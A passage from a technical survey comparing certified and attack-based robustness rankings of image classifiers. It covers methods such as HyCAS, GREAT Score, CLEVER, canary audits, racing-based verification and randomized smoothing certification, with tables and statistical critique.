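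| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

The table allows nine comparisons between two methods in the same setting. In six of them, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy rank the methods differently. On TinyImageNet, the two rankings are exact opposites. CC-DIST accounts for most of the differences, since it has the highest attacked accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy in two of the three settings.

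CC-DIST's low certified accuracy is partly due to the experiment's settings, which Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT. They acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-DIST. CC-DIST's developer reports a certified accuracy of 64.60% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, nearly five points above the figure in the table.

Certified and attack-based rankings can agree over part of a training setting's range and disagree over the rest. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight different weights on the interval-bound term. As they reduced the weight, accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply. Someone choosing among the eight networks by AutoAttack accuracy would therefore favour those trained with the smallest weights, despite the drop in certified accuracy.

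### A defence with internal randomness

HyCAS, by contrast, seems to lead both the certified and the attack rankings. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) built it from layers with limited Lipschitz constants and added random filters and random noise inside the network. They compared it with earlier smoothing methods, including DRS and ARS, on four sets of medical images. The certified accuracies below are for a noise level of 0.5.

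| Images | Method | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | DRS | 56.2% | 73.5% |
| | ARS | 60.1% | 74.6% |
| | HyCAS | 63.4% | 88.2% |
| Retinas | DRS | 51.8% | 56.5% |
| | ARS | 51.5% | 57.6% |
| | HyCAS | 53.2% | 71.8% |
| Chest X-rays | ARS | 54.7% | 72.8% |
| | HyCAS | 58.6% | 86.9% |
| Skin lesions | ARS | 55.1% | 52.7% |
| | HyCAS | 60.4% | 65.8% |

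HyCAS comes first in both columns for all four datasets. The rankings differ only on the retinal images, where DRS and ARS swap places. Their certified accuracies there differ by 0.3 points, well within the variation between training runs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the certificates use the ℓ2 norm and the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step, while the attack could change each value by up to eight steps.

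The columns probably also describe different trained networks. On the skin images, HyCAS has 93.1% accuracy at radius 0 in the certified results but 74.6% accuracy without an attack in the attack results. Dhar and colleagues describe separate training for the two tests, using noisy images for the certificates and adversarial examples for the attacks. The table therefore compares training methods and does not show that any single HyCAS network leads on both measures.

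The attacks may also have been too weak for a randomised defence. Dhar and colleagues computed the perturbation using one fixed draw of random filters and noise, then tested it on one fresh draw. A perturbation that works on one draw can fail on the next, even when another perturbation would work on most draws. Attackers usually avoid this problem by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Dhar and colleagues do not describe doing this, although they note that such attacks have often broken earlier randomised defences.

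They argue that holding the noise fixed gives the attack well-defined gradients, so HyCAS's advantage is unlikely to come from gradient masking. But the gradient for one noise draw can differ greatly from the average gradient, which an attacker needs to fool the model reliably. HyCAS leads ARS by 13 to 14 points under attack but by only 2 to 5 points in certified accuracy. An attack that averages gradients over many noise draws would show how much of the larger lead is real.

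Dhar and colleagues report that ordinary randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25 certifies 15.7% of the chest X-rays at radius 1.0. But with their stated 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, no certified radius at that noise level can exceed about 0.95. Either they used different settings from those they describe, or some of the certified accuracies are wrong.

Adding the parts of HyCAS one at a time to an ordinary smoothed model for CIFAR-10 raised both certified and attacked accuracy at every step. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 rose from 32.4% to 44.3%, and accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from 57.5% to 70.1%. The five versions therefore rank in the same order on both measures, which suggests that a change to a network can improve both. However, several of the parts add randomness, which may have made the attack less effective while the network became more robust.

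### GREAT Score and rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings of n models as one number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the three ways to train a student, the correlation between certified and attacked accuracy is −0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 at 8/255 and −1 on TinyImageNet. With only three models in each setting, one swap can change the value a great deal.

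Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, calculated correlations for a larger group of models. Their score uses images from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data. For each image, the score is

√(π/2) · max(p_true − p_other, 0),

where p_true is the classifier's output for the correct label and p_other is its highest output for any other label. GREAT Score is the average over the generated images. It needs one run of the classifier per image and no access to gradients, so it was about 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack in their tests. It also works on commercial services that return only probabilities.

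Researchers ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's leaderboard for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. They also ran AutoAttack on 500 generated images.

| Rankings compared | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| RobustBench and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The scores they list for the individual models give 0.62 instead of 0.66 for the original score. To calibrate it, they rescaled the classifiers' outputs with a temperature, a number that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. They chose the temperature that best matched the distances found by another attack, Carlini and Wagner's (CW), on the same 17 models. The calibrated score therefore depends on an attack, but it isn't just a copy of the CW result, because the CW distances have a correlation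 of only 0.75 with RobustBench.

#### What the score certifies

Li and colleagues describe GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on the average robust radius over the generated images. That cannot be true of every classifier, because the formula uses only the classifier's outputs at each image, not at nearby points. Suppose inputs are single numbers from 0 to 1, and a classifier gives label A a probability of 1 below 0.5 and label B a probability of 1 at 0.5 and above. If the generated inputs are 0.49 and 0.51, with true labels A and B, each gets a score of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, although the distance to an error is only about 0.01.

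GREAT Score's theory relies on Stein's lemma, a result about averages over Gaussian noise. Averaging a classifier's outputs this way makes them change slowly, even where the original outputs jump. Randomized smoothing depends on the same fact. But a guarantee based on this fact covers the averaged classifier, not the original one that GREAT Score evaluates.

In the GREAT Score experiments, the average score was below the average CW distance for all 17 models. This is consistent with the score being a lower bound on the robust radius but does not prove it, since the CW distance is an upper bound on that radius. Changing the temperature leaves every predicted label and robust radius unchanged, but calibrating it raised one model's score from 0.112 to 0.909. GREAT Score is therefore better understood as a measure of confidence on images the model labels correctly.

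#### What a high correlation shows

Among these 17 models, those with more confident correct predictions after rescaling tend to resist AutoAttack better (correlation 0.90), so the score could be a useful first filter. But the score is not a certified radius, so this correlation doesn't show that certified radii agree with attacks. It also doesn't show that either ranking is right, since both measures may share an error.

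The correlation may not hold for other models. RobustBench accepts only deterministic models with usable gradients, and Li and colleagues selected those with accuracy above zero under attack. An ordinary network can be highly confident on clean images and have almost no robustness, so adding a few such networks could lower the correlation considerably.

A score can also correlate highly with RobustBench over a whole list of models and still be wrong about the one someone wants to choose. The original score's top model ranks seventh on RobustBench, and its second-place model ranks 13th. After calibration, the same model ranks first in both rankings.

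The ImageNet result in *GREAT Score* is less informative because it covers only five models. The text gives a correlation of 0.8 and a caption gives 0.9, but the listed scores confirm 0.8. Five models in random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 about once in 15 tries.

Rankings from attacks can also differ from one another. On the CIFAR-10 test set, rankings from AutoAttack at ℓ2 sizes of 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95. This disagreement is a milder form of the crossings that Risse and colleagues found in attack curves. The correlation fell to 0.73 when generated images replaced the test set. Some of that drop is due to chance, because an accuracy of 86% on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and many of these models are closer together than that.

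### CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues also proposed in 2018, resembles a certificate but can make the same kinds of errors as an attack. Like a Lipschitz certificate, it divides the margin between two scores by the fastest rate at which that margin can change, but it considers only the region near the input. Finding the fastest rate is hard, so CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points in that region and estimates the largest gradient using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values.

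If the estimated rate of change is too low, the estimated radius is too large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and shows that gradient masking can inflate the estimated radius. In an extreme case, the version of the small network that rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero at practically every random point, so its estimated rate of change is zero and its estimated radius is infinite, although its true robust radius is 0.55.

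*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends CLEVER against part of this criticism. The method uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, so extreme probabilities do not hide the gradient. It also samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradient is misleading. The paper accepts that steps such as rounding the input need separate treatment.

These features make CLEVER less likely to give a misleading estimate, but they do not make the estimate a proof. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, thousands of random samples can miss a narrow steep region, and an attacker needs only one path through it. CLEVER can overestimate robustness for the same reason PGD can, so a CLEVER ranking that agrees with a PGD ranking adds little independent evidence.

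### Auditing models with mislabelled training images

Attacked accuracy describes an average test image. Jung and Szyller propose looking for cases where the model is much weaker by placing "canaries" in the training data. A canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label, usually the one another model ranks as second most likely. After training, they check whether the new model has learned the wrong label, then use PGD to look for a small perturbation that restores the right one.

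One study tested three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, replacing 1% of the training images with canaries.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (PGD) | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three models' accuracies under the ordinary attack are within three points of one another, but the share of canaries that PGD restored differs by 27 points. TRADES has the lowest restoration rate, so the audit would rank it first if a low rate counted as robust, even though it also has the lowest accuracy under attack.

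That would be a doubtful way to rank models. Restoring a canary corrects an error, so a model whose canaries are harder to restore has spread wrong labels over larger regions. The rates also refer to different sets of canaries, since each model learned a different share. The audit does show that an average can hide very fragile images, but its scores do not measure how robust a model's correct predictions are.

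The audit is more clearly useful for certified models, because a label change inside a certified radius would refute the certificate. Attacking canaries is a harder test of the certificates than attacking ordinary images, most of which lie further from a decision boundary. Jung and Szyller found no such label changes for randomized smoothing or for CROWN-IBP, a certified training method. Canaries also had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 for smoothing and 0.009 compared with 0.046 for CROWN-IBP, so the certificates identified the fragile images without an attack.

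### Attacks with a guarantee

An attack that was certain to find an adversarial example whenever one existed would remove the main weakness of attack rankings. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, offer a more limited guarantee for an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a small substitute network to copy the target model's labels on images near the chosen one.
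2. Use the substitute's gradients to find an input that changes the substitute's label.
3. Try this input on the target model, and stop if it succeeds.
4. If it fails, add it to the substitute's training data with the target's label, and search a smaller region around it.

The guarantee depends on how far the substitute's outputs can change within the shrinking region. Let δ be the initial search radius, t the factor by which the region shrinks, γ a limit on the substitute's rate of change, and κ half its minimum confidence gap on its training images. The method succeeds by round n − 1 at the latest, where n is the smallest number for which

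tⁿ⁻¹ · δ · γ ≤ κ.

Once the region is this small, the substitute gives every point in it the same label. The proof assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round, so the target must have been fooled earlier to avoid a contradiction.

The method depends mainly on this assumption. If the target model is truly robust within δ, no adversarial example exists, and the attack on the substitute must fail at some point. A failed search therefore means that either the target is robust or one of the assumptions did not hold, with no way to tell which. Unlike a complete verifier, the method never proves robustness.

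The guaranteed number of rounds can also be large, about 250 with the published values δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99 and illustrative values γ = 10 and κ = 0.1. In the ImageNet experiments, the attack used about 490 queries per image, including 300 to train the first substitute, and tried ten inputs per round. The remaining queries would have allowed only about 20 rounds, so the attack's success probably came more from good search than from the guarantee.

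The search fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested, at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the next best method in the same test. The 0.153 average exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, so either the attack left the region that the guarantee covers or the distances use another scale. Smaller attack distances give tighter upper bounds on robustness, which helps someone compare services whose internals are secret. Someone with full access to the models can use their gradients directly and has less need for a substitute.

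### Using both rankings

Someone who needs a proven guarantee should rank classifiers by certified accuracy and use attacks to check the certificates and break ties. If the goal is to find the model that is hardest to attack, accuracy under attack should usually get more weight, because certificates for large adversarially trained networks are often close to zero however robust the networks are. This depends on the attack suiting the model. Relying on accuracy under attack is much safer for a deterministic network that shows no warning signs under AutoAttack than for a defence like HyCAS, whose randomness the attack did not average out.

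Reporting certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at the same norm and perturbation size also shows how much of a ranking remains uncertain. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST leads AD-CERT by 1.6 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 5.4 points in certified accuracy. CC-DIST's robust accuracy is between 59.80% and 69.97%, and AD-CERT's is between 65.20% and 68.38%. AD-CERT has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, either network could be harder to attack.

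At 8/255, the same two networks can almost be ranked with certainty. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 35.60% and CC-DIST's attacked accuracy is 35.69%, a difference of nine images in 10,000. If a verifier certified ten more images for AD-CERT, or an attack succeeded on ten more for CC-DIST, AD-CERT would be provably more robust on this test set.

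## Choosing a model with limited test inputs and computing time

AD-CERT's narrow lead over CC-DIST at 8/255 could easily reverse on a different 10,000 images. A test set is only a sample of the inputs a model will receive in use. Because certification is slow, researchers often certify only a few hundred inputs per model, and a ranking based on so few inputs can be due to chance.

### Sampling error

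If a model's certified accuracy over all the inputs it might receive is p, its certified accuracy on n random test inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points with 500 inputs and 0.5 points with 10,000.

To compare two models, it helps to certify both on the same inputs. Suppose a verifier checks models A and B on the same 500 inputs at one radius, with these results:

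| | B certified | B not certified |
|---|---|---|
| A certified | 220 | 40 |
| A not certified | 25 | 215 |

A has a certified accuracy of 52% and B has 49%, a lead of 3 points. McNemar's test for paired results uses only the 65 inputs on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these inputs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) ≈ 1.86,

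which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. (An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.08.) Two equally good models would thus produce a gap of at least this size in roughly 6% to 8% of test sets. Someone who has to choose now should still take A, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. If the true lead is 3 points and the models differ on 13% of inputs, it takes about 1,130 inputs to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

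The standard error of A's lead is 1.6 points here. It would be 3.2 points if each model had its own 500 inputs, because one model might then get an easier set. Testing both models on the same inputs reduces the error most when they fail on the same ones, as certified models often do. *CTBENCH* tested six MNIST networks, each trained with a different kind of certified training, on 10,000 images at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3. Its verifier certified all six networks on 9,180 images and none of them on 452. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be 6,816 and practically zero.

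The full counts imply that two of these networks differ on about 163 images on average. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore about 0.13 points, compared with 0.34 points if each network had its own test set.

### Picking the best of many

The model that wins a comparison usually scores higher than its true accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true certified accuracy of 50%, and we test each on 500 inputs. Some will score above 50% by luck, and we will pick the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 1.87 × 2.2 ≈ 4 points too high.

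Shared failures reduce this bias, since an easy test set raises every model's score without helping any one model win. If each pair of models differs on 13% of the inputs, as A and B do, the winner's score is about 2 points too high. Significance tests on every pair don't solve the problem either. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average, even though all the models are equal.

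Choosing the model on one set of inputs and certifying it on a fresh set removes the upward bias from its score. This takes little extra computation, because only one of the 20 models needs the second round. The fresh score still has a standard error of 2.2 points. The bias returns if someone is disappointed by that score, tries the runner-up on the same fresh inputs, and keeps whichever model does better.

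### False certificates across a test set

Randomized smoothing adds another source of error, because the usual α of 0.001 allows an average of up to ten false bounds on p_A per 10,000 inputs. If the noise is independent across inputs, the chance of more than 20 false bounds is below 0.2%. Reusing the same noise for every input doesn't change the average, but the errors can then occur together.

Ten errors among 10,000 inputs change certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so they can affect only very close rankings. On 500 inputs, the expected number of errors is at most 0.5, which is negligible compared with the sampling error. Even when a bound is false, the radius computed from it may still be correct, because a smoothed network is often robust beyond the radius given by the formula.

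A user who needs every certificate in the set to hold needs a smaller α, because at α = 0.001 at least one of 10,000 bounds could well be wrong. Setting α to 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ limits the chance of any error in the set to 0.1%. With σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, this lowers the radius of an input with 90% agreement only from about 0.632 to 0.627. The largest possible radius falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### Racing

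Complete verification can take an hour or more for one input, so it makes sense to stop testing weak models early. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, do this with a race between the candidate networks. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Start with every network in the race and a score of zero for each.
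2. Run the verifier on the next input for every network still in the race. Add one point if it proves the network robust, and none if the network misclassifies the input, the verifier finds a counterexample or time runs out.
3. Eliminate every network whose score is below the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the inputs run out, then choose at random among the remaining networks.

In this version, a single input can eliminate a network. If we compare A and B from the earlier example on their 500 inputs, one at a time in random order, the first input on which they differ determines which network we keep. The probability of keeping B is 25/65, or 38%, although A has the higher certified accuracy on the full set.

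#### Waiting for statistical evidence

F-Race, an older racing algorithm, eliminates networks only after a statistical test finds a difference. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, adapts it to certification with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models. For k networks, let Cⱼ be the number of inputs certified for network j and Rᵢ the number of networks certified on input i. Then

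Q = (k − 1)(kΣCⱼ² − (ΣCⱼ)²) / (kΣRᵢ − ΣRᵢ²).

Inputs on which all the networks pass or all fail do not affect Q. With two networks, Q equals the square of McNemar's z.

For example, suppose the verifier certifies three networks, A, B and C, on 12 inputs, only A and B on six more, only A on two and only C on one. The totals are 20, 18 and 13, so Q = 2 × (3 × 893 − 51²)/(3 × 51 − 135) ≈ 8.7. If the networks were equally good, Q would exceed 6.0 only about 5% of the time. F-Race would therefore run follow-up tests and eliminate any network found to be significantly worse than the best.

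F-Race repeats the test after every input, so the chance that it eliminates a network by luck at some point is well above 5%. Such an elimination does little harm if the network is no better than those that remain, but F-Race does not prove that the last network left is significantly better than the others.

#### Starting with the hardest inputs

König also improves the method by changing the order of the inputs. For each network, he calculates Δ, the difference between its two highest outputs, and starts with the inputs that have the smallest Δ. A small Δ suggests that the input is close to a decision boundary. In his experiments, inputs with counterexamples tended to have smaller Δ values than inputs that the verifier proved robust.

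Suppose network X fails on 30 of 100 inputs and network Y fails on 35. If Δ put every failure first, both would score zero for 30 rounds. In round 31, X would pass and Y would fail, so the simple race would correctly eliminate Y. With a perfect order, the race always finds the network with the highest certified accuracy. With an imperfect order, Y might pass an input before X does, and the race would wrongly eliminate X.

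Each network receives the inputs in its own order, so in any given round the networks are tested on different inputs. Their results are no longer paired, so Cochran's test does not apply. König therefore combines sorting only with the simple race.

#### Results

König tested the methods on networks with a wide range of architectures and training methods, using the first 100 test images and a limit of one hour per check.

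| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 31 | 27 |
| ℓ∞ size | 0.04 | 0.008 (about 2/255) |
| Time to verify every network on every image | 1,381 hours | 558 hours |
| Time for the race with sorted inputs | 12.8 hours | 13.2 hours |
| Networks with no image proved robust | 12 | 15 |

The sorted race was 108 times as fast as full verification on MNIST and 42 times as fast on CIFAR-10. König measured the quality of each choice by its regret, the best network's certified accuracy minus the chosen network's. The sorted race had zero regret on both datasets. All the other methods also had zero regret on MNIST, but the simple race without sorting chose a worse network on CIFAR-10.

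These results are less general than the speed-ups make them seem. Nearly half of the networks were not proved robust on any image, so they were easy to eliminate. Some MNIST networks were robust on all 100 images, and no race can eliminate such a network. König ran the unsorted methods with 200 random orders, but sorting gives each network only one order, so the evidence for the sorted race is one success on each dataset.

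Zero regret also means only that the race chose the same network as full verification on the same 100 images. With so few images, certified accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points. Even if every disagreement between two networks favours the same one, an exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements to give a p-value below 0.05, so a lead of less than 6 points cannot be significant at that level.

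Timeouts count as failures, so the race favours networks that the verifier can handle quickly. This suits someone who wants the strongest guarantee available within the time limit, but the network that is hardest to attack may be eliminated early.

A more cautious rule eliminates a network only when it can no longer catch the leader, so it never changes the result of full verification. For example, if the leader has 60 points after 70 of 100 inputs and another network has 25, the second can finish with at most 55. This rule saves much less time. A compromise is to remove clearly weak networks with F-Race, use the time saved to certify the finalists on several hundred more shared inputs, and then certify the winner on a fresh set.

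### Cheaper certificates for smoothed models

Certifying 20 smoothed classifiers on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 35 days at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. The simplest way to save time is to reduce N, the number of noisy copies per input.

#### Fewer noisy copies

A budget of 50 million network runs covers 500 inputs with 100,000 copies each, or 5,000 inputs with 10,000 copies each. At a certified accuracy of 50%, the second plan reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points. It barely lowers the radius of an input with 90% agreement, but it reduces the radius by about a sixth for an input with full agreement. More inputs are therefore usually better for comparisons at small and medium radii, while comparisons at large radii need more copies per input.

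The guarantee still holds with fewer copies because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any N fixed in advance. Seferis and colleagues certified LLaVA, the model that answers questions about images, with as few as 100 copies. The average radius was about half what it was with 10,000 copies, and certified accuracy, averaged over radii, was about 15% lower. On four A100 graphics cards, certifying one input took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. They also estimate that the average loss of certified accuracy, compared with unlimited copies, is at most about z/√N, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This bound is 33 percentage points for 100 copies and 3.3 for 10,000, although the losses they measured were much smaller.

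The ranking of models by average radius is less reliable than the robustness guarantee because it can change with N, the number of copies. Every model should have the same N, and if the top models have similar average radii, they should be compared again with a larger N.

#### Stopping early

Some inputs need fewer copies than others. If 990 of the first 1,000 copies agree, the input's radius is already clearly above a modest threshold. But someone who checks the Clopper–Pearson bound repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment has more than an α chance of error. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its bounds all hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, whenever the sampling stops.

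*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a method of this kind, Betting CS, in a comparison on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last row shows the paper's own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing (LBS).

| Certification method | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | With noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
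| Betting CS | With noise | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| Standard sampling | Without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| LBS | Without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

Betting CS stays within half a point of standard sampling at these radii and takes about an eighth of the time. It is the most attractive of the faster methods for choosing among smoothed models because it still tests the actual network on noisy copies of each input.

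#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

LBS is faster still because it runs the network on the clean input and estimates how noise would change the scores. It treats most of the network as linear near the input, which makes the noisy scores follow a bell curve. It then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a simpler Dirichlet distribution and draws samples from it. The vote among these samples gives a lower bound on p_A, which goes into the usual radius formula.

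The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of Dirichlet samples, but not the error from replacing the network with an approximation. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the noise changes the scores very little. But the radius calculation subtracts nothing for the remaining difference, and the theorem does not cover the error from treating the network as linear.

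The table shows how large the total error can be. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be at least 0.977. LBS certifies this radius for 75.2% of the images on a network trained without noise. Standard sampling of such a network on noisy copies finds a reliable majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of the images. If both rows use the same network and images, the network's votes contradict the LBS certificate for at least two thirds of the images.

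LBS does not preserve the order of models either. Under standard sampling, training with noise raises certified accuracy at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%. Under LBS, networks trained with noise score somewhat lower than those trained without it. The paper attributes this to the approximation fitting noise-trained networks less well. A developer who used LBS to choose between the two would therefore pick training without noise, which gives almost no certified robustness under standard sampling.

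#### A calibrated surrogate

*RRISE* also replaces sampling with a single network run, but it measures its approximation error and corrects for it. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the base classifier's votes on noisy copies would split. It then corrects the surrogate's predictions in three steps:

1. Take a set of calibration images that played no part in training the surrogate.
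2. For each image, subtract a sampled lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's chosen label from the surrogate's own estimate.
3. Choose an offset δ large enough to cover all but a small share of these differences.

For a new image, the method subtracts δ from the surrogate's estimate and puts the result into the radius formula. If the surrogate's estimate is 0.95 and δ is 0.05, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.90), or 1.28σ.

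The guarantee from *RRISE* is weaker than the one from standard sampling. Standard sampling limits the chance of error for each input separately, while *RRISE* limits it only on average over new inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images. Its errors may therefore be concentrated in one class or among difficult images. The limit is also not guaranteed to hold for images altered by an attacker, because they do not come from that source.

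The main experiments also allow a failure rate of 25%, or up to 2,500 false bounds in 10,000 on average. Even the strictest rate tested, 1%, allows ten times as many false bounds as the usual α of 0.001. On all four datasets, certified accuracy at radius 0 with a 25% failure rate was within 0.84 points of the result from standard sampling at the same rate.

Despite this closeness, the method may rank models incorrectly, because each model needs its own surrogate and a poor surrogate needs a larger offset. On CIFAR-100, the *RRISE* surrogate certified 33.9% of the images, while an older kind of surrogate for the same task, with the same calibration, certified 17.8%. A difference between two models' results could therefore come from their surrogates.

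The surrogate doesn't save time in a typical comparison. Training it requires 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, and CIFAR-10 has five times as many training images as test images. *RRISE* takes less total computing time than standard sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 certifications per model. The surrogate is better suited to a deployed model that must certify a long stream of inputs.

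### Choosing a training method

Someone choosing among finished networks can compare their scores directly, even if one network was tuned more carefully during training. Differences in tuning matter a great deal, however, when choosing a method to train a new network. A method may have won a published comparison because its developers tuned it carefully and copied an older method's score from an earlier paper.

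*CTBENCH* tested this by retraining certified networks with the same codebase, architecture and verifier, and with systematic tuning. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over plain interval bound propagation (IBP) in percentage points of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP is a recent method that combines an adversarial loss with interval bounds.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Lead in earlier papers | Lead after retuning |
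|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The large leads on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet mostly remain, while the small leads shrink by about three quarters. Retuning reverses one ranking, on MNIST at 0.3. IBP was 0.30 points behind SABR, a method that applies interval bounds to a small box around an adversarial example, and is now 0.12 points ahead. The shared code alone raised IBP's certified accuracy only from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%.

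Differences of about 0.1 points are too small to rank the methods. On MNIST at 0.3, the standard error for an average pair of networks is about 0.13 points, not counting variation between training runs. Earlier papers typically trained each network with three random seeds and reported only the best result, which on average raises a score by about 0.85 times the standard deviation between seeds. *CTBENCH* uses the same fixed seed throughout, which removes this advantage.

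Tuning on the test images can also bias scores. IBP's 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the highest of four results with different regularisation weights, all measured on the images used for the final score. With 10,000 images, this raises the score by at most about half a point, which is small compared with MTL-IBP's 8-point lead in that setting but larger than the leads on MNIST.

A single score also doesn't show the tradeoff between ordinary and certified accuracy. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original paper reported an ordinary accuracy of 79.24% and a certified accuracy of 62.84%. *CTBENCH* retuned SABR and reported 77.86% and 63.61%. Neither network is better on both measures, so the better choice depends on what the user needs.

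Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its configurations that can't be beaten on one measure without doing worse on the other. They searched for these configurations automatically, with the same budget for each method, and often found networks that beat published ones on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their fronts for SABR and MTL-IBP dominate the results in both *CTBENCH* and the original papers, so even the systematic tuning in *CTBENCH* had missed better settings.

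They conclude that recent progress is smaller than it seemed, especially at large perturbation sizes, and that no method is best everywhere. SABR generally does better when ordinary accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. To save time, they used a fast incomplete verifier during the search and ran complete verification only for the final scores, so the search may have missed configurations whose networks are robust but hard to bound.

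The best method also depends on how much tuning the user has time for. *CTBENCH* needed up to 250 training runs to tune a method for one setting. A developer with time for only five runs may do better with a method that has fewer hyperparameters to tune, even if another method performs better after 250.
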